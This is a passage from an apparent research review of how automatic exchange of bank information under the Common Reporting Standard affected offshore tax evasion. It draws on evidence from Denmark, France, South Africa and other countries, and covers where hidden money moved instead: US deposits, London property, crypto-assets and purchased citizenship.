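The researchers' range of 56% to 95% reflects the statistical uncertainty in the three responses but treats the 30.1 billion kroner of hidden wealth as known. That figure is much less certain than the range implies, because it is the difference between two larger numbers, one of which, the amount Danes would have declared anyway, has a confidence interval of 23.3 billion to 71.5 billion kroner. At the lower end, hidden wealth would have been 54.2 billion, and the same responses would have closed only 42% of the gap. The upper end is impossible, since it would leave 6 billion of hidden wealth when Danes repatriated more than twice that amount.

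Boas and colleagues checked the 30.1 billion kroner against an earlier estimate that did not use CRS data. Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman had used global investment statistics to estimate that undeclared Danish wealth in havens equalled 2.4% of Denmark's GDP in 2007. Applying the same percentage to 2019 GDP, and assuming people held half of the money in their own names, gives 27.2 billion kroner. On that basis, automatic exchange would have closed 84% of the gap.

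The two totals are close, but the older one covers only havens, while the newer one includes accounts in other countries. It also assumes that hidden wealth would have grown in line with the economy for twelve years. So 70% is a reasonable central estimate, but the true figure could be nearer to half.

Uncertainty about how much money returned because of the CRS has little effect on the estimated share closed, because money that returned for other reasons must be subtracted from both the hidden total and the response. If repatriation were 7.2 billion kroner instead of 13.2 billion, hidden wealth would have been 24.1 billion, and the share closed would still be about 70%.

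A bigger limitation is that all these calculations cover only accounts in people's own names. Danish households held 46% of their reported offshore wealth through holding companies. The evidence on that wealth is thinner but points in the same direction. Transfers to Danish households from haven accounts whose owner was based in another haven, typically a shell company, rose by about 500% relative to the comparison group. Audits of holding companies also suggest that about as much detectable evasion remained there as in personal accounts. But the tax authority audited only 26 of 4,619 such companies and did not choose them at random. The researchers also could not see payments between companies.

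Boas and colleagues estimate that automatic exchange brings in about 358 million kroner a year in extra tax, 294 million of it from repatriation, and costs the Danish tax agency and financial firms 47 million a year. The extra tax is small relative to a national budget, but it is 7.7 times the cost, even if the policy had no effect on wealth in holding companies.

Earlier policies achieved far less. People who used the amnesty disclosed about 1 billion kroner, roughly a twentieth of what automatic exchange brought into compliance or within reach of an audit. Under the European Union's Savings Directive of 2005, banks in Switzerland and several other havens either reported the interest earned by EU residents or withheld tax on it. Johannesen, Larsen and Riedel describe how account owners widely avoided the tax by putting their accounts in the names of offshore companies. For Denmark, the directive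 reached less than 100 million kroner of income a year, while the wealth affected by automatic exchange would produce about 1 billion a year at a return of 5%.

### France's disclosure programme

Behaviour changed similarly in France, but a tax amnesty played a much larger part there. *Global Transparency and Tax Enforcement on Foreign Capital* (Davoine, Le Guern Herry and colleagues, 2026) linked the reports France received to the tax returns of its whole population. French residents have had to declare foreign accounts since 1990, but fewer than 150,000 taxpayers did so in 2012, compared with nearly 400,000 in 2018. Among taxpayers who filed online, the number declaring foreign financial income rose more than eightfold.

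Some of this growth could reflect more people investing abroad. Davoine and colleagues therefore compared people who had declared a foreign account before 2013 with people who had not. The two groups declared similar amounts of foreign income in 2011 and 2012 but began to diverge in 2013. By 2017, the people who had not previously declared an account reported about €250 million more than the others. Some of them may have opened their first foreign account later, which could create a rise even without any evasion. But when the researchers sorted people by what they had declared up to 2010, the groups still diverged only from 2013.

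France opened a disclosure programme that same year. People with hidden accounts could pay several years of back taxes and interest in return for reduced penalties, and ministers indicated that they would not be prosecuted. By the end of 2017, about 45,000 households had disclosed some €32 billion in assets, around 90% of which were in Switzerland. The state collected about €7.8 billion in immediate revenue. A similar programme in 2009, when the French tax office could obtain Swiss data only on request, had yielded about €7 billion in disclosed assets and €1.2 billion in revenue.

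The government presented the new programme as a last chance before automatic exchange began. Excluding its participants from the comparison reduces the 2017 difference from €250 million to about €180 million. In 2014, participants accounted for more than half of the foreign financial income in the study's tax returns.

It is hard to know how many of the French households would have come forward without the prospect of automatic exchange. French courts had begun to convict people named in data leaked from the bank HSBC, and some cases were widely publicised. Banks were also becoming wary of helping clients evade tax. But Denmark's amnesty suggests that the prospect of exchange mattered. It offered similar terms but closed two months before the G20 endorsed automatic exchange, and fewer than 200 people used it. France has about twelve times Denmark's population, but more than 200 times as many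 households came forward there.

Researchers who study amnesties usually know only what the participants chose to admit. Davoine and colleagues could compare participants' declarations with what foreign banks later reported. The number of participants who declared a foreign account closely matched the number in the bank reports, and both fell to just under 15,000 by 2021. This suggests that people were closing their accounts rather than hiding them again. They declared slightly less in interest and dividends than the banks reported, but differences in how people fill in the French forms could explain the gap.

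The French study does not estimate what share of the tax gap closed. It does not yet cover money that people brought home without joining the programme, which was the largest response in Denmark.

### South Africa's partial response

*Does global financial transparency improve tax compliance in developing countries?* (Johannesen, Larsen and Riedel, 2026) is the first detailed study from a developing country. It uses reports on about a million foreign accounts belonging to South Africans. By 2021, these accounts, plus a few whose balances the researchers estimated, held about $85 billion, around 20% of South Africa's GDP and about twice earlier estimates.

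South Africans declared about $200 million of foreign financial income a year between 2012 and 2015. By 2017 the figure had risen to about $400 million a year, where it stayed. But foreign banks were reporting about $800 million a year, so roughly half remained undeclared. The true share may be higher, because some banks fail to report accounts. The calculation also depends on an estimate of capital gains, which the bank reports do not include, but the pattern was similar for interest and dividends alone.

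No bank reports exist for 2015, but if South Africans' true foreign income was already about $800 million that year, new declarations closed about a third of the gap between true and declared income, reducing it from $600 million to $400 million. In Denmark, new declarations closed about a fifth of the gap, and repatriation closed most of the rest. The South African study does not measure repatriation, so the full effect there could be considerably larger than a third.

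The people who responded also differed between South Africa and Denmark. The number of South Africans declaring more than $100,000 of foreign income almost tripled between 2015 and 2017, while the number declaring less than $10,000 hardly changed. In Denmark, most of the new declarations came from small accounts. Johannesen and colleagues suggest that many Danes with large accounts had already emptied them, or that the Danish authorities pursued small accounts more strictly.

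South African audit data support the explanation that taxpayers responded to the risk of being caught. The tax office corrected about 10% of returns in a given year. Among people with similar incomes and similar foreign accounts, those who left out their foreign income were on average only about 1 percentage point more likely to have their return corrected than those who declared it. The difference was almost zero for the smallest amounts and almost 5 points for the largest. The taxpayers who faced the greatest additional risk had also changed their behaviour most.

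People who left foreign income off their returns were about 5 percentage points less likely to be audited than similar people who declared it. If the tax office had compared every return with the bank reports, it would have audited almost everyone who left income out. The researchers think the tax office treated declared foreign income as a sign of complicated finances, and therefore of likely errors, so it audited honest taxpayers more often. Once audited, people who had hidden income were more likely to receive a correction, so their overall risk of a correction was slightly higher.

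The reports were also hard to match to taxpayers. In 2019 the researchers could link only about 60% of the reported money to an individual taxpayer, mostly because of missing tax numbers. There is little sign that evaders arranged this, since most banks supplied the numbers either for all their South African customers or for none, and the accounts without one tended to be small and outside tax havens.

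South Africans with low incomes left out almost 80% of their foreign income, compared with about 40% for those at the very top. But the richest 1% owned so much of the wealth that they accounted for more than half of the undeclared income. Stricter enforcement would therefore mainly affect the rich, although they had already become more compliant than others.

Boas and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of Colombia by Bachas, Hernández and others. They say its results, like those from France and South Africa, point to large improvements in compliance.

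### How far the Danish result applies elsewhere

Boas and colleagues expect their findings from Denmark to be informative about other countries with well-funded tax offices, for two reasons. First, they report that almost every important offshore bank has at least one Danish customer, and these banks must send the same kind of report to every participating country. Second, the Danish tax office does not make unusually aggressive use of the data. It fills in much of a taxpayer's return in advance with information from Danish employers and banks, but leaves the taxpayer to add foreign income.

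Unlike banks in many countries, Danish banks report to the tax office. Where domestic banks do not report, an evader could bring money home and continue to hide it. Repatriation was the largest part of the Danish effect, so the same flow of money home might produce much less tax in those countries.

The effect may also vary between havens. Davoine and colleagues cite *Lost in Information* (Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that the results of automatic exchange depend on the institutions of the countries involved. An account holder has less reason to move money out of a haven that seldom inspects its banks. If a country's residents mainly use such havens, the Danish average could overstate the effect for that country.

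In a 2024 summary of their work, *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange*, Boas and colleagues warned that developing countries with less capacity to process the reports might benefit less. Most of these countries were not receiving any reports. Johannesen and colleagues report that in 2022 more than 80% of high-income countries had adopted the CRS, compared with less than 40% of upper-middle-income countries, less than 20% of lower-middle-income countries and no low-income countries.

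The Common Reporting Standard's reciprocity rule obliges even a government whose banks have few foreign customers to collect data that will mostly benefit other countries. The Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation also points out that a tax office must invest heavily before it can use the reports it receives. For a country that cannot afford this investment, joining may bring costs and little revenue.

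The South African results weaken that argument but don't refute it. Declared foreign income doubled even though the tax office matched the reports poorly and seldom penalised people for omitting income. A country might therefore gain a good deal by concentrating on the largest foreign accounts and ignoring most of the small ones. But South Africa is an upper-middle-income country, and its tax office could pursue at least some of the people with large accounts. No low-income country had taken part, so it is unknown whether taxpayers would respond where the tax office could not do even that.

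Chambers' *Private Wealth 2026* (2026), a legal guide, lists more countries due to begin automatic exchange: Cameroon in 2026; Mongolia, Papua New Guinea, Paraguay and Cabo Verde in 2027; and Fiji, Tunisia and Zambia in 2028. Such dates can slip. Morocco had planned to start in 2025 but now expects to start by 2028 at the latest.

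## Where the money went instead

Some people who emptied their accounts in tax havens moved the money beyond the reach of the CRS instead of bringing it home. They could deposit it in the United States or buy property, crypto-assets, or papers that made them appear to live in another country. Deposits in American banks and offshore purchases of British property both rose at about the time the CRS was introduced. There is much less evidence on crypto-assets and purchased residence.

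### Deposits in the United States

Exchange on request mostly moved money from havens with treaties to havens without them. The CRS left evaders with fewer places to move their money. In early 2020, the countries that had not committed to it included Algeria, Bangladesh, Egypt, the Maldives (which has since joined), Vietnam and the United States. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2018) point out in *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* that the United States was the only one with a major financial centre.

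The 2020 revision of the study used international figures on bank deposits from late 2014 to September 2017. It followed the deposits of residents of 41 EU and OECD countries in six havens: Switzerland, Luxembourg, Hong Kong, Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man. It compared these with the same residents' deposits in 23 countries that are not havens.

After a haven passed its CRS law, deposits there fell by 11.9% relative to deposits in the other countries, or about $46 billion on average deposits of $389 billion. The fall was 11.5% if counted from January 2016, when the first group of countries began to collect data.

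This is close to the 11% that Johannesen and Zucman found for treaties providing for information exchange on request, but the two figures are not a fair comparison, because the CRS came on top of those treaties and the European Union's Savings Directive already covered most of the depositors in the sample. Among residents of OECD countries outside the EU, whom the directive did not cover, deposits fell by 27.9%. The study also begins more than a year after the G20 endorsed automatic exchange, so it misses people who moved their money early, as many Danes did.

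Casi and colleagues found that from January 2016, deposits in the United States by residents of the same 41 countries rose by 10.9%, or about $60 billion, relative to deposits in other non-havens. They found no significant rise in Britain, a comparable financial centre that had joined the CRS, or in any of the four havens they tested in the same way.

The American increase is larger than the fall in the six havens, so it could in principle account for all the money that left them. But the figures are not broken down by individual depositor, so they cannot show whether, for example, a German who closed an account in Jersey then opened one in Miami.

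The American result is also less secure than the result for havens, because it depends on a single country. Anything else that made American banks more attractive in early 2016 would look like an effect of the CRS. Casi and colleagues checked that the American economy had not grown unusually fast, but this would not rule out interest rates as a cause. The Federal Reserve raised its rate in December 2015 for the first time in more than nine years, while rates in the euro area were near or below zero. Some Europeans may have moved savings into dollars to earn more interest.

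Deposits that companies in havens kept in American banks rose too, by at least 17.7%, or about $83 billion. That estimate has no comparison group, and the figures include deposits from ordinary businesses.

A second study, by Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz and summarised in Economic Policy, had better data on who owned the deposits because it used unpublished figures that separate households from companies. Household deposits in havens fell by 28.5% when the countries involved signed up to automatic exchange, while total non-bank deposits fell by 12.5%. Households owned about 35% of the non-bank total, so their withdrawals alone would explain about 10 of the 12.5 percentage points. In the havens that supply separate figures for households, these withdrawals came to about $70 billion. The researchers estimate about $119 billion for all the havens that report bank deposits, assuming households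 own a similar share of deposits in each.

In the havens with detailed data, households shifted some deposits to places that had not yet joined the system. No such shift appeared in a wider group of havens, which publish only a combined total for households and companies. The shift may have been too small to see in those totals, or it may have occurred only in the smaller group.

Bank deposit data may also understate how much money moved. Janský and colleagues, whose results appear in the EU Tax Observatory's *Who owns offshore real estate?*, found that investors shifted assets towards places that had become more secretive relative to others. The shift was stronger for shares and bonds than for deposits, and seemed stronger for money from poorer countries.

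The United States had attractions besides its absence from the CRS. It does not tax most of the interest that foreigners earn there, and it has long been an easy place to set up an anonymous company. In an experiment that Casi and colleagues cite, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2015) posed as customers and sent 2,336 inquiries to American firms that form companies. Only 62 of the replies asked for a document with a photograph. Congress later required companies to tell the Treasury who owned them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States.

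No later rule has closed this route, and other governments have no means of obliging American banks to report.

### Property

Suppose the dentist in Lyon closes the Singapore account and uses the $2 million to buy a London flat through a company in Jersey. The flat is not a financial asset, so no firm has to report it under the CRS. Until 2022, the British land register would have shown only the name of the Jersey company.

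Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2022), in *Will we ever be able to track offshore wealth?*, tested whether many people did this. They used the register's list of properties in England and Wales bought by foreign companies, which contains more than 143,000 purchases between 2000 and 2020. Companies based in havens made over 90% of them. Because the register gave a price for only 36% of the purchases, they estimated the other prices from each property's type, location and purchase date.

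They also lacked the owners' names, so they used leaked files such as the Panama Papers, together with Luxembourg's company register, to see where the owners of many offshore companies lived. More than half of the people with companies in Jersey, for example, lived in Britain. The researchers called a haven highly exposed to the CRS if more than 75% of its known company owners lived in countries that committed to the standard in 2013 or 2014. Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man and Luxembourg met this test. The British Virgin Islands, Panama and the Cayman Islands did not.

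From 2000 to mid-2013, companies from the two groups of havens spent similar amounts on property in England and Wales. Spending from the highly exposed havens jumped in the third quarter of 2013, when the G20 endorsed automatic exchange, while spending from the others did not. The difference averaged about £150 million per haven per quarter until the end of 2017. During these years Britain was also raising taxes on property owned through companies, but those taxes applied to both groups. The other havens had some customers from CRS countries too, so the comparison probably understates the effect. Very expensive properties account for part of the rise, and the evidence is weaker for an increase in the number of purchases than for an increase in their value.

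Bomare and Le Guern Herry then identified about 3,000 of the actual owners by matching the buying companies to the leaked files. These owners accounted for less than 4% of the purchases by value, but the timing of their purchases is consistent with a response to the CRS. Residents of G20 countries began to buy more just after September 2013, while residents of other early adopters did so only after their governments committed to the CRS in the spring of 2014. Only residents of countries with high top income tax rates showed a significant increase, as one would expect if they were trying to avoid tax.

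Bomare and Le Guern Herry estimate that the CRS led people to move £16 billion to £19 billion into property in England and Wales from 2013 to 2016. Scaling this up globally, they conclude that 24% to 27% of the financial wealth that left havens because of automatic exchange went into property.

The British estimate is much more reliable than the global one. London attracts unusually large amounts of foreign money, and buyers there could easily hide behind a company, so other cities may have received much less. The global share also depends on other researchers' estimates of how much money left the havens. The abstract of a revised version, *Avoiding Transparency through Offshore Real Estate* (Bomare and Le Guern Herry, 2025), gives no global share and concludes only that property makes up a growing part of offshore portfolios, partly because automatic exchange leaves it out.

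FATCA has the same gap, and Americans may have used it too. De Simone, Lester and Markle (2020) found that after FATCA, property prices rose more in markets open to foreign buyers than in markets that restrict them. They also found signs of greater investment in art. These results agree with the British ones, but prices alone don't show who was buying or how much of their money had been in undeclared accounts.

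Britain acted first against anonymous ownership. In 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, it required offshore companies that own British property to name their ultimate owners in a public register. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (*The End of Londongrad?*, 2025) found that purchases by companies from tax havens then fell relative to those by other foreign companies. The fall remained when they left out the havens that Russians favoured, so sanctions alone do not explain it. They found no strong evidence that buyers switched to suspicious British companies. Some owners still kept their names out of the register.

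The French tax office does not automatically receive the information in a public register. In December 2025 the OECD published an agreement that lets tax authorities automatically exchange data on foreigners' property. About 25 governments, including Britain's, said they intended to join by 2029 or 2030, so the London flat would go unreported for several more years.

The agreement also covers only information that is readily available to a country. If its land register lists a Jersey company and nobody has recorded who owns it, the dentist's name may still not reach France. Bomare and Le Guern Herry argued in 2022 that governments would first need to improve their registers to systematically record who buys property through a company.

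### Crypto-assets

An evader could also convert a bank balance into bitcoin or another crypto-asset. The methods researchers used for deposits and property do not work well here. Banking statistics do not count crypto-assets, and the public record of transactions shows the sending and receiving addresses but not the names or countries of the people involved.

Crypto-assets cannot have absorbed much of the early flight of money from havens, because they were worth less than $20 billion worldwide at the end of 2016. By then, the property market in England and Wales alone had received a similar sum or more because of the CRS. The crypto market later grew to trillions of dollars, so it could hold far more hidden wealth now, but its size does not show how much of that wealth came from undeclared bank accounts.

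The OECD responded with the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework, which resembles the CRS (*Tax Policy Handbook for Crypto Assets*, 2024). Firms that trade crypto-assets for customers must collect and check self-certifications, much as banks do.

But a crypto firm reports yearly totals of what the customer bought, sold and transferred in each kind of asset, rather than a balance and income. If a customer bought $1 million of bitcoin in March and sold it all in October, the year-end balance would be zero, but the report would still show both amounts.

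The framework depends on a firm in the middle to report transactions. The owner of a self-hosted wallet controls the digital tokens directly through software, and no firm sees what happens to them. A crypto firm must report how much a customer moves to such wallets, so the tax office may learn that $1 million left the firm. If the owner then spends the tokens or swaps them directly with someone else, nobody has to report it.

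Firms in the first participating countries had to start collecting data in January 2026, and the first exchanges are due in 2027, so in late 2026 nobody could yet measure whether the framework had changed what people declare. By the end of 2025, nearly 50 jurisdictions had announced plans to start exchanging data in 2027, and more than 20 others in 2028. The United States planned to start in 2029, joining the system for crypto-assets while staying outside the one for bank accounts. Argentina, El Salvador and Vietnam had made no commitment.

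### Purchased residence and citizenship

The dentist could also keep the Singapore account and claim to live in another country, to try to have the report sent there instead. Several countries offer citizenship or residence permits in return for an investment or donation, and some require the buyer to spend little or no time there.

The dentist, who lives and works in Lyon, would still owe tax in France after buying a Caribbean passport. But the passport, together with an address in the same country, could make a false self-certification of tax residence look reasonable. The bank would then report the account to a Caribbean government with no interest in taxing it, and France would receive no report.

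*Lost in Information* lists this among the known gaps in the CRS and cites Langenmayr and Zyska's *Escaping the exchange of information* (2023). They found that deposits in tax havens rose after a country began to sell citizenship. One would expect this if buyers used their new papers at the bank, because a French depositor who claims to live on the island would appear in the statistics as an islander. But the evidence is indirect. Some buyers really do move, and others want a second passport to travel more freely or leave an unstable country.

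FATCA follows citizenship, so an American abroad escapes reporting by giving up a passport rather than acquiring a second one. Casi and colleagues note that De Simone and colleagues found more Americans renouncing their citizenship after FATCA. An American who legally renounces has left the American tax system, whereas the dentist with the Caribbean passport is still evading French tax.

In October 2018 the OECD published a list of schemes that it considered high-risk for the CRS. These gave buyers a low tax rate on foreign income and did not require them to spend much time in the country. The OECD told banks to take the list into account and suggested further questions, such as whether the customer had spent more than 90 days in another country that year and where they had filed tax returns. The revised CRS includes this guidance. It also requires customers to disclose every tax residence,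 which makes it harder to mention only the convenient one.

These rules still depend on the customer's answers. The dentist can lie about time spent in Lyon, and a bank in Singapore has few ways to check. Governments have also challenged the schemes themselves, usually for reasons other than tax. In April 2025, for example, the European Union's highest court ruled that Malta's sale of citizenship broke EU law.

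### Flight and compliance

Adding up the estimates for each route would not give total flight. Someone might move money from Jersey to Miami and then use it to buy a London flat, so the sum would count it twice. The studies also cover different years and kinds of wealth.

Records on individual taxpayers are more informative, and in Denmark they show far more compliance than flight. But the Danish estimate starts from the accounts that foreign banks held in 2019 and the money that had returned to Denmark by then, so it would miss wealth that Danes had already moved into foreign property. If a quarter of the money that left havens went into property, as in the global estimate, and the rest came home, another 4.4 billion kroner would have been hidden in property. The share of the tax gap closed would then fall from 76% (before the researchers' rounding) to 66%, and compliance would still be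 the larger response.

Other owners kept their money where it was and still did not comply. Some had accounts that the CRS did not require their bank to report. According to Bomare and Collin, the rules left out 81% of the wealth that residents of participating countries held at one Isle of Man bank. Others relied on havens that had adopted the rules but barely enforced them.

*Lost in Information* measures how much enforcement matters, using records of every bank transfer into Norway from 41 havens. The CRS could expose the person behind an account in one haven whose direct owner was based in another, such as a Swiss account belonging to a Cayman company. The paper compares transfers from these accounts with transfers from accounts whose direct owner was in the same haven as the bank, which the CRS was not expected to affect. When havens with strong enforcement began to collect CRS data,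 transfers to Norway from the exposed accounts rose by as much as 73%, but transfers from havens with weak enforcement did not change.

The tax office receiving the data also made a difference. Across many countries, haven deposits fell by 26% on average after automatic exchange began. The fall was almost twice as large for residents of countries with highly digitised tax offices as for those of countries with less digitised ones. Digitisation predicted the fall more consistently than the tax office's overall resources did. Countries do not become digitised or strict at random, so something else about them could explain part of these differences, but the results held without the richest countries. The fall also does not show whether people declared the money or moved it into something else.

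The terms of disclosure may have influenced that choice. Norway charged no penalties to people who disclosed hidden wealth, and disclosures there rose sharply around 2014. In Britain, which did charge penalties, Bomare and Le Guern Herry found no comparable peak. British residents were instead the largest group of buyers they could identify behind the offshore companies that owned property in England and Wales.

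## Which accounts still escape, and what tax offices do with the reports

In the five countries with the best early data, CRS reports covered on average between 54% and 70% of residents' estimated wealth in offshore financial centres. Some of the rest is in exempt accounts, and some is in accounts that firms should have reported but did not. Tax offices also cannot link every report to a taxpayer. When Danish auditors checked cases in which a bank had reported more income than the taxpayer, about half of the missing income turned out to be a mistake.

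### How much offshore wealth the reports cover

For 2022, the OECD counted almost €12 trillion in reported accounts, while the EU Tax Observatory estimated that households held $11.5 trillion in offshore financial centres. The totals are similar but measure different things. The OECD figure counts joint accounts more than once. It also includes the accounts of ordinary trading companies and accounts outside financial centres, such as a German account that a Polish worker kept after leaving Germany.

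To make a fairer comparison, Boas, Collin and colleagues asked 34 governments for more detailed figures. Nineteen did not reply or refused, citing confidentiality, although the researchers wanted only national totals. Five governments gave enough detail to separate out the wealth individuals held in financial centres, in their own names or through passive companies.

The researchers compared this with estimates of each country's offshore wealth, which come from a gap in international investment statistics. If a Dane holds American shares through a Swiss bank, the United States records that a foreigner owns them, but neither Denmark nor Switzerland records them as an asset. Economists add up these missing assets to estimate how much wealth households hold through banks in financial centres.

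| Country | Share of estimated offshore wealth in the reports | Share after correcting for double counting |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Over 100% | 72% |
| Denmark | 63% | 63% (already corrected) |
| United Kingdom | 88% | 52% |
| Slovenia | 44% | 44% (already corrected) |
| Spain | 63% | 37% |
| Average | About 70% | 54% |

The correction reduced the Danish total by 41%, and the researchers applied the same percentage to Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. That percentage may be too high for those countries, because the correction removed 44% of the Danish wealth held through passive companies in financial centres but only 16% of the wealth in people's own names, and Danes use companies unusually often. The comparison also leaves out accounts reported under FATCA, and including them would raise the coverage somewhat.

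The same team later collected data from 26 countries. In *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?* (Boas, Collin and colleagues, 2026), coverage ranges from 38% to 93% among the countries with the most detailed figures, so an average is a poor guide to any one country. Errors in the estimates of offshore wealth may explain part of the variation.

Wealth missing from the reports is sometimes still taxed. In 2019, about 20,000 Danes declared foreign income although the tax agency had not matched them to any report. Finding out why an account is missing requires a bank's own records, because the reason can't be determined from national totals.

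### What one bank's records show

In November 2019, a group that publishes leaked data released files that a hacker had taken from the Isle of Man branch of Cayman National Bank. The files covered about 4,500 customers and 37,000 accounts, and included the reports the bank had prepared for the authorities. Bomare and Collin used the files to work out who owned each account, whether the CRS required the bank to report it, and whether the owner appeared in a report. They left out trusts because unrelated changes in British tax rules had affected them.

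In 2018, investment entities held 81% of the wealth that residents of participating countries kept at the bank, directly or through companies. Those entities or their managers, rather than the bank, had to report the owners, and the leak does not show whether they did. Foreign tax offices would have learned of about 90% of the wealth at the bank if all of them reported, but only about 10% if none did.

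The bank was responsible for the other 19%. It appears to have reported half of that wealth, while 32% of it fell into gaps in the rules and 18% went unreported for no reason the researchers could identify.

Active companies based on the Isle of Man, which the bank could treat as domestic customers, accounted for much of the 32%. In 2017, owners from participating countries held as much as 48% of their company-account deposits, excluding those of investment entities, through active companies in places to which the island sent no reports.

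The exemption for older company accounts below $250,000 covered another 6% to 17% of those deposits, depending on the year. Only the year-end balance counts, so a company with $400,000 could stay exempt by moving $200,000 to another bank in December and bringing it back in January. The study does not show how many companies did this.

Beer and colleagues also warned that relatives might split their shares in a company to avoid being reported. A bank has to report only people who own more than 25% of the company, so if five siblings each owned a fifth, the bank would name a senior manager instead.

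The unexplained 18% does not prove that the bank broke the rules. The bank may have had information that was not in the leak, or read an ambiguous rule differently, and the researchers may have misclassified some customers. The researchers did notice that the bank did not seem to report passive companies with Indian owners, although the Isle of Man was exchanging data with India.

Accounts in people's own names were much less likely to escape reporting than company accounts. The bank reported about 89% of the reportable wealth in these personal accounts in 2016 and almost all of it by 2018. For company accounts that the researchers considered reportable, the share was 60% to 77%.

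Customers seem to have noticed the difference. After a country announced that it would join automatic exchange, companies with owners there became about 10% more likely to close their accounts than other companies. Individuals were about 3% more likely to close theirs in the three months before a reporting period began. Over time, the bank's number of individual customers from participating countries fell relative to the number from elsewhere. The number of company owners did not fall in this way, which suggests that new ones replaced those who left.

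This was a small bank, with about $200 million in deposits at its peak, and other banks may have fewer investment entities among their customers. But the Isle of Man had more than 9,000 reporting institutions in 2021 and only 11 banks. Tax havens generally have more reporting institutions per person than their income would predict, so the same weakness probably exists elsewhere.

### When the owner controls the reporting firm

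Many investment entities are large funds whose managers have no reason to hide an investor, but others have a single owner. Suppose the dentist in Lyon asks an adviser in Cyprus to manage part of the Cyprus company's $2 million. According to the EU Tax Observatory, this can be enough to turn a passive company into a financial institution under the CRS. The duty to report the dentist then passes from the Singapore bank to the company, which the dentist controls, or to the adviser, whom the dentist pays.

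Under FATCA, lawyers call this the shell-bank problem, because an American can create a "financial institution" whose only customer is its owner, which turns third-party reporting into self-reporting. Bomare and Collin cite Noked and Marcone (2023), who describe high-profile cases in which Americans used such entities to hide large sums. The cases prove that the method works, but they don't show how much of the 81% was hidden, and nobody has measured how often investment entities fail to report.

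Bomare and Collin propose that banks report every account they hold, including those of investment entities, as does the EU Tax Observatory. Banks already collect much of the necessary information for their anti-money-laundering checks. On the Isle of Man, the authorities could then concentrate on 11 banks. This would work well for a company with one owner, but it would be harder for a fund with thousands of investors, because the fund keeps the list of investors and its bank may never see it.

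### The Danish test for missing reports

A tax office cannot easily count reports it never received. Boas and colleagues found a way to estimate how many are missing in Denmark, where domestic banks tell the tax agency about transfers abroad.

They identified 20,383 people who moved money to or from their own account in a foreign country in both 2019 and 2020. These people must have had the account at the end of 2019, so a bank there should have reported them. The tax agency could match only 48% of them to a report from that country.

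Some of the others may have been in reports that the agency received but could not match. It received about 312,000 reports on individuals that year and matched 68% of them. Even if foreign banks had reported every one of the 20,383 people, the researchers would therefore have expected matches for only 68%. The shortfall is 20 percentage points out of 68:

(68 − 48) / 68 ≈ 0.29

Based on unrounded figures, foreign banks apparently sent no report for close to 30% of these account holders.

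The calculation assumes that reports about these people were as easy to match as reports about everyone else. If the agency could have matched 80% of them, perhaps because people who use an account regularly keep their address up to date, the missing share would be 40%. If it could have matched only 60%, the missing share would be 20%.

The sample may also be unusual. Some people may move money openly because they know their foreign bank will not report them. But careful evaders may avoid transfers altogether, since Danish banks report those transfers. The researchers warn against applying the result to everyone with a foreign account.

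By value, about 17% of the wealth was missing. That figure is less reliable because nobody knows the balance of an unreported account, so the researchers estimated those balances from the reported accounts of people with similar wealth and transfers. They used the 17% to calculate the 11.1 billion kroner of unreported accounts in their tax gap estimate.

The share of missing account holders was 81% in 2016, the first year of data collection, when few countries took part. It fell to 39% in 2017 and 26% in 2018, then rose to 30% in 2019. Banks seem to have learned quickly at first and then stopped improving, although the series ends too early to be sure.

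A missing report does not always mean that a bank did something wrong. The bank may not have known that a customer had moved to Denmark, or the customer may have used a purchased passport to claim residence elsewhere. Other banks may have left people out on purpose. The test cannot distinguish between these causes, and it covers only accounts in people's own names. The Isle of Man records suggest that banks leave out a larger share of the money held through companies.

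### Matching reports to taxpayers

Tax offices match most reports about individuals. Boas, Collin and colleagues give overall match rates of 82% in Germany, 95% in Belgium, and 96% in Norway and Spain. Denmark's rate for individuals is lower, at 68%, but countries count matches differently. Denmark accepts only near-certain matches, while Belgian officials work through difficult cases by hand.

Davoine and colleagues linked 70% of the accounts reported to France for 2021 to an income tax return. They count a report as unmatched if the tax office can identify the owner but cannot find a return from that person. The unmatched accounts tended to be small, so the matched ones held 85% of the wealth.

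Accounts held by companies and other entities are a bigger problem. Their match rate was 72% in Belgium and 39% in Germany. In the 16 countries of the first coverage study, they made up about 3% of accounts but 48% of the wealth. In France, matched company accounts were 0.5% of all accounts but contained 36% of the money. Their average balance was about €2.9 million, compared with less than €27,000 for matched individuals.

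Matching an account to a company may not reveal who owns the company. In Denmark and the United Kingdom, only about 60% of accounts held by passive companies came with information on the beneficial owner. For the rest, the tax office might know that a shell company had $2 million in Singapore but not whose money it was. Overall match rates don't show this problem, because they count a $500 account the same as a $2 million one.

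Much of the unusable data comes from small firms. About a quarter of the foreign institutions that report to Denmark send only reports that the tax agency cannot match, and almost all of these institutions send fewer than 50 reports a year. The agency can usually match a higher share of the reports from larger banks.

### What tax offices do with a match

The cheapest use of a report is to tell the taxpayer about it. In mid-2018, the Danish tax agency wrote to people it had matched to a report for 2016, telling them it knew about their foreign accounts. In June, about 8% of the recipients corrected their 2016 tax returns, compared with less than 1% of similar people who received no letter. The agency did not choose the recipients at random, so the letters may not explain the whole difference. But corrections rose sharply in the months when the letters went out.

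Other countries have published little about how they use the data. Boas, Collin and colleagues found four that had published useful descriptions. Norway made limited use of its reports before 2022 because they arrived late, did not clearly identify owners or gave uncertain amounts. It then concentrated its audits on wealthy people and began sending reminders to others. Belgium analyses the data for signs of large-scale fraud.

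The United Kingdom estimated that 4% of the individuals it had matched to a report understated their foreign income in the 2018–19 tax year, leaving about £300 million of tax unpaid. In Slovenia, taxpayers had declared only 19.7% of the accounts in the reports for 2023. Slovenians have to declare only certain types of account, so the rest were not necessarily used to evade tax.

### What the Danish audits found

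A tax office can look for evasion by subtracting the income on a tax return from the income in the bank reports. Boas and colleagues tested this with the Danish tax agency. For 2019, they found 3,655 people who had declared at least 5,000 kroner (about $800) less in interest and dividends than their banks had reported. The differences totaled 122 million kroner.

The agency set out to audit the 100 people with the largest differences and a random sample of the others. It completed 543 audits. Scaled up to all 3,655 people, the results imply that about 63 million kroner was really undeclared, roughly half the apparent total.

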